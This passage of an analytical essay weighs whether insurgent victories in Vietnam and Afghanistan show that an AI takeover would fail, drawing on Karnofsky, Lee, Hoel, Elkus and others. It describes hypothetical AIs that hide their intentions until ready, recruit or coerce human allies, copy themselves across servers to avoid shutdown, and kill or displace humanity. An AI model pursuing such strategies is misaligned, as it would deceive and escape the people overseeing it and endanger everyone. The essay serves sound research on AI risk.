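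Payne's longest games lasted 40 turns, and none of the experiments included a long occupation that used up resources the model needed for its other goals.

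## Do Vietnam and Afghanistan show that an AI takeover would fail?

One reply to warnings about AI takeover is that the United States couldn't hold Vietnam or Afghanistan, so an AI couldn't hold the world. Spelled out, the argument goes:

1. In Vietnam and Afghanistan, the strongest armies in the world failed to control people with far fewer resources.
2. So superior power or intelligence is not enough to control people who keep resisting.
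3. To take over, a misaligned AI would have to control people who keep resisting.
4. Therefore an AI takeover would fail.

The argument appears mainly in forum threads and readers' comments, and nobody well known seems to have defended it at length in print. Feffer lists the Vietnamese, Iraqi insurgents and the Taliban among those who beat better-equipped American forces, but he is writing about states that use AI in war. Lindsay similarly warns of "long bloody wars that AI fails to win", meaning wars that people start because they trust their software too much. A reader's comment in the online magazine The Argument comes closer, comparing faith in a million artificial Einsteins with the US Air Force's old faith that bombing alone could win wars.

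The closest published version of this argument is in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on the web developer Maciej Cegłowski's website, Idle Words. He recalls that in the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to kill emus that were damaging crops. The birds scattered, avoided pitched battles and disappeared into the landscape, and the army gave up. Cegłowski is partly joking, but he reasons the same way, from a case in which a cleverer side with better weapons lost to guerrilla tactics.

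The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, answered Cegłowski in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). It argued that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptable side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. The emu example supports MIRI's argument. The emus won a limited war, in which the Australian government sent only a few soldiers with two machine guns because emus mattered very little to it. When the government later paid bounties instead, hunters killed tens of thousands of emus.

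### What the two wars can prove

Vietnam and Afghanistan show that superior power doesn't guarantee control, but they don't show that an AI takeover would fail, because the stronger side usually wins. The weaker side won only about 30% of the wars on Arreguín-Toft's list. Even Afghanistan's reputation as the "graveyard of empires" is undeserved. *Fireside Friday* (2021), a post on the military history blog ACOUP, points out that for about two thousand years Afghanistan was mostly either the site of large states or under outside rule. Alexander the Great conquered it, though many people believe he lost there.

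The wars are also weak evidence about how much a large advantage in intelligence would help. The Americans had more aircraft, money and shells than the Vietnamese, but their generals were not cleverer in the way that an advanced AI might be cleverer than people. The emu hunt did involve a large gap in intelligence, but it went badly for the humans only while they were putting in little effort.

One forum commenter argues from Afghanistan that we can't separate what a power is capable of from what it wants. The United States could have killed most Afghans with nuclear weapons, but it couldn't create an Afghan government that would survive on its own, so whether it was strong enough depends on which goal we mean. This is a good point, but it weakens the analogy, because the American failure is evidence about an AI only if the AI wants something similar from people.

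### An AI that starts out weak

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes a more general argument that doesn't rely on either war in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, an essay in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective. He imagines an AI 100 times smarter than people at everything people do. If it played chess with only a king and pawns, an average player with a full set of pieces would beat it. In StarCraft, a computer game about building armies, a great human player could probably beat it just by starting 30 seconds earlier. Hoel argues that numbers and resources matter more as games get more complicated, because chance and missing information upset clever plans. He concludes that a lone AI trying to conquer the world would lose, because it would begin with almost nothing against everyone else's armies.

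Hoel is surely right that intelligence can't make up for every disadvantage, but the assumption that the AI would be alone and begin with nothing is doubtful. One of Hoel's readers replied that people may hand over so many decisions to AI that they end up in the hopeless position themselves.

Hoel's argument is also hard to reconcile with the argument from Vietnam. Hoel expects the side with fewer resources to lose, but the Vietnamese communists won with far fewer resources than the United States. If an AI starts out weak, Vietnam is therefore a reason to worry about it.

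Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes how a weak start might go in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky doesn't assume superhuman intelligence. He supposes that AIs can do whatever a skilled person working remotely can do, and that for some reason they co-ordinate to overthrow humanity. Their advantage is numbers, because training an AI takes vastly more computing than running it. Karnofsky assumes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations for training and 10¹⁴ a second to run one copy:

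10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computers that trained the AI could therefore run about 300 million copies of it for a year, over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The assumptions are rough, but even if the estimate is 100 times too high, there would still be three million copies. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers.

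At first, people could still attack or switch off most of the servers. The AIs would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could safely run servers and factories. They might get one through human allies, recruited with money, threats or a promise of better treatment later. These allies would officially own the property, so the authorities might not notice it. Until they were ready, the AIs would mostly behave themselves. Karnofsky compares them to a population that avoids doomed attacks on its government until it can rise up together.

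This is close to Mao's protracted war, with the AI as the insurgent and human governments as the stronger side. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of "Robot Insurgency", a RAND exercise with the same roles. Participants play senior American officials who have to respond to AI agents that have spread out of control through the world's infrastructure.

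Such an AI might have a better sanctuary than the mujahideen had in Pakistan. Vox notes that current models already run across several data centres, and that a rogue AI could copy itself to any server it had access to. Getting rid of it might then mean shutting down large parts of the internet, which governments would be very reluctant to do. As long as its position kept improving, the AI could win by surviving.

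### Could it build an army unnoticed?

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, answered Karnofsky in a comment there. He imagined an AI that has a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers and is trying to build killer robots. In most rich countries, he argued, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive. The workers will realise what they are making, and some will tell the government. On a deserted Pacific island, the AI would first have to build ports and airports, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Small hidden workshops could make small arms but not the heavy equipment for a world war.

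Human insurgents have also had trouble hiding the factories that heavy weapons require. The Viet Cong could hide rifles in a village, but North Vietnam's tanks came from big factories in allied states, which did not have to hide them.

The military writer Adam Elkus raises a different difficulty in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023). An AI without a body would depend on people, and people are unreliable. When Vladimir Putin planned the invasion of Ukraine, informants, spies and senior officers all reported what he wanted to hear, and he badly misjudged how Ukrainians would respond. An AI's hired accomplices might likewise cheat it or tell it comforting lies. Elkus says these problems don't decisively refute the takeover scenarios, but he complains that in those scenarios only people run into them.

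In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Lee adds that people can get help from other AIs, so he asks whether the best AI will be much smarter than people advised by the second-best one. Karnofsky had already replied to a version of this, arguing that it doesn't help for many companies and governments to have AIs if those AIs are willing to co-ordinate against people. But he assumes this co-ordination for the sake of argument, and if it failed, the 300 million AI copies in his scenario would be on different sides.

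Lee's objections are strong against an AI that has to arm itself in secret, but much weaker if governments and companies build the robots for it, because it would then already have the permits it needs. This happens in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The United States and China race to automate their industry and armed forces, and in the darker of the scenario's two endings, the AIs that run them kill nearly everyone. Lindsay thinks the scenario rests on dubious assumptions about how fast AI will improve, but this objection applies more to the timetable than to the outcome of such a war.

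Lee accepts that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He proposes keeping AI away from weapons and key infrastructure. Karnofsky expects people to hand over much of this control because doing so will be profitable. So they disagree more about whether people would let an AI run a robot economy than about who would win a war against one.

Other writers who consider much more advanced machines are pessimistic. In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (2023), Ben Zweibelson, a veteran of Iraq and Afghanistan, foresees battlefields within a century where people can't compete at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled the chapter on the conflict in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) "We'd Lose". A largely critical review of that book, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, still grants that a superintelligence could probably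 kill us.

### Comparing the wars with a takeover

Suppose an AI has overcome these difficulties and become the stronger side. The table shows how its position would differ from that of the United States in Vietnam or either superpower in Afghanistan.

| Feature | In the wars | In an AI takeover | Whom the difference helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Neither superpower tried to kill the whole population | An AI might | The AI |
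| Stakes | Losing did not threaten the superpower's survival | People might switch the AI off or build a rival | The AI |
| Home to withdraw to | The superpower had one, out of the insurgents' reach | The AI may have none, or may keep copies in a safe place | Depends on where its computers are |
| Local co-operation | The superpower needed a local government that could survive | The AI needs workers until robots replace them | People at first, then the AI |
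| Patrons and sanctuary | Foreign states armed and sheltered the insurgents | A worldwide takeover leaves no foreign states | The AI |
| Local knowledge | Foreign soldiers struggled to tell fighters from civilians | The AI may speak every language and watch people through their devices | Probably the AI |

The occupiers' restraint probably matters most. The mujahideen kept fighting despite enormous civilian losses, but the Soviet Union wanted Afghans to obey its allies in Kabul and never used nuclear weapons there. Neither Vietnam nor Afghanistan shows whether a resistance could survive an enemy willing to kill everyone.

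Having no home to retreat to could make an AI either harder or easier to defeat. Rhodesia's settlers fought on past the point when Britain would have left, and an AI with nowhere to go might do the same. But people fighting an AI might live next to its power stations, whereas the Viet Cong had no way to sabotage an aircraft factory in California. They could therefore do the AI far more damage than insurgents could do to the United States, which would give it good reason to move its computers or clear people away from them.

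Losing outside help would be very serious, because insurgents without a sanctuary have rarely won. People might still have such help if the takeover were incomplete. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a forum post, argues that the outcome depends critically on what the rogue AI is up against. If other AIs stayed on the human side, they could support a resistance as China and the Soviet Union supported North Vietnam.

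It is less certain that an AI would understand the people it was trying to control. Elkus points out that people are good at deceiving systems that monitor them. Uber and Lyft drivers, for example, have worked together to trick the companies' software into raising fares. A resistance could likewise feed an AI false information. But an AI with its own cameras would depend on informants much less than Putin did, who had to rely on subordinates who were afraid of him.

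People might also lack the obvious common enemy that Mack thought united insurgents. *More thoughts on the human AGI war* predicts that an AI would make slow, hidden moves that never cause general alarm. People might then disagree about whether a takeover had begun, whereas Vietnamese villagers knew who the foreigners were.

### Control without occupation

The wars are good evidence that an army can win battles without gaining control of the people, as Akhromeyev explained to the Politburo. An AI that needed people to work for it or inform on their neighbours could have the same trouble.

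An AI short of machines and supplies would also struggle. Chips fail, and replacing them takes mines, power stations and specialised factories in several countries. If people still ran most of these, an AI that wrecked the economy to defeat them might soon stop working.

That argument is about capacity, though, and the United States had plenty of capacity when it left Vietnam and Afghanistan. An AI short of machines would be more like the South Vietnamese army, which was rationing ammunition by the end of 1974. The AI could overcome its shortage by waiting until people had built more machines, whereas waiting did nothing to restore American willingness to fight in Vietnam.

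The argument's weakest step is the assumption that an AI would have to control people who keep resisting. Karnofsky counts humanity as defeated if AIs kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. An AI with a sufficiently deadly biological weapon, and robots to keep its power stations running, could kill everyone without occupying any territory.

An AI might also ignore people. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article on the educational site AISafety.info, accepts that an AI might not hunt down people in remote places who posed no threat. They could still die later if the AI's industry kept growing until data centres and factories covered the land, or until waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable. Like the Lakota, these people would have nothing the stronger side wanted except the land they lived on. They couldn't wear down the AI's will to fight, because it wouldn't be fighting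 them.

Or an AI might persuade people to let it rule. Elkus doubts that anyone can steer the public so reliably, and cites American health officials' failure to get people to wear masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. But getting millions of people to change their habits is harder than getting them to leave a system alone when it seems to work. The Viet Cong and the Taliban could find recruits because many people already wanted the foreigners to leave.
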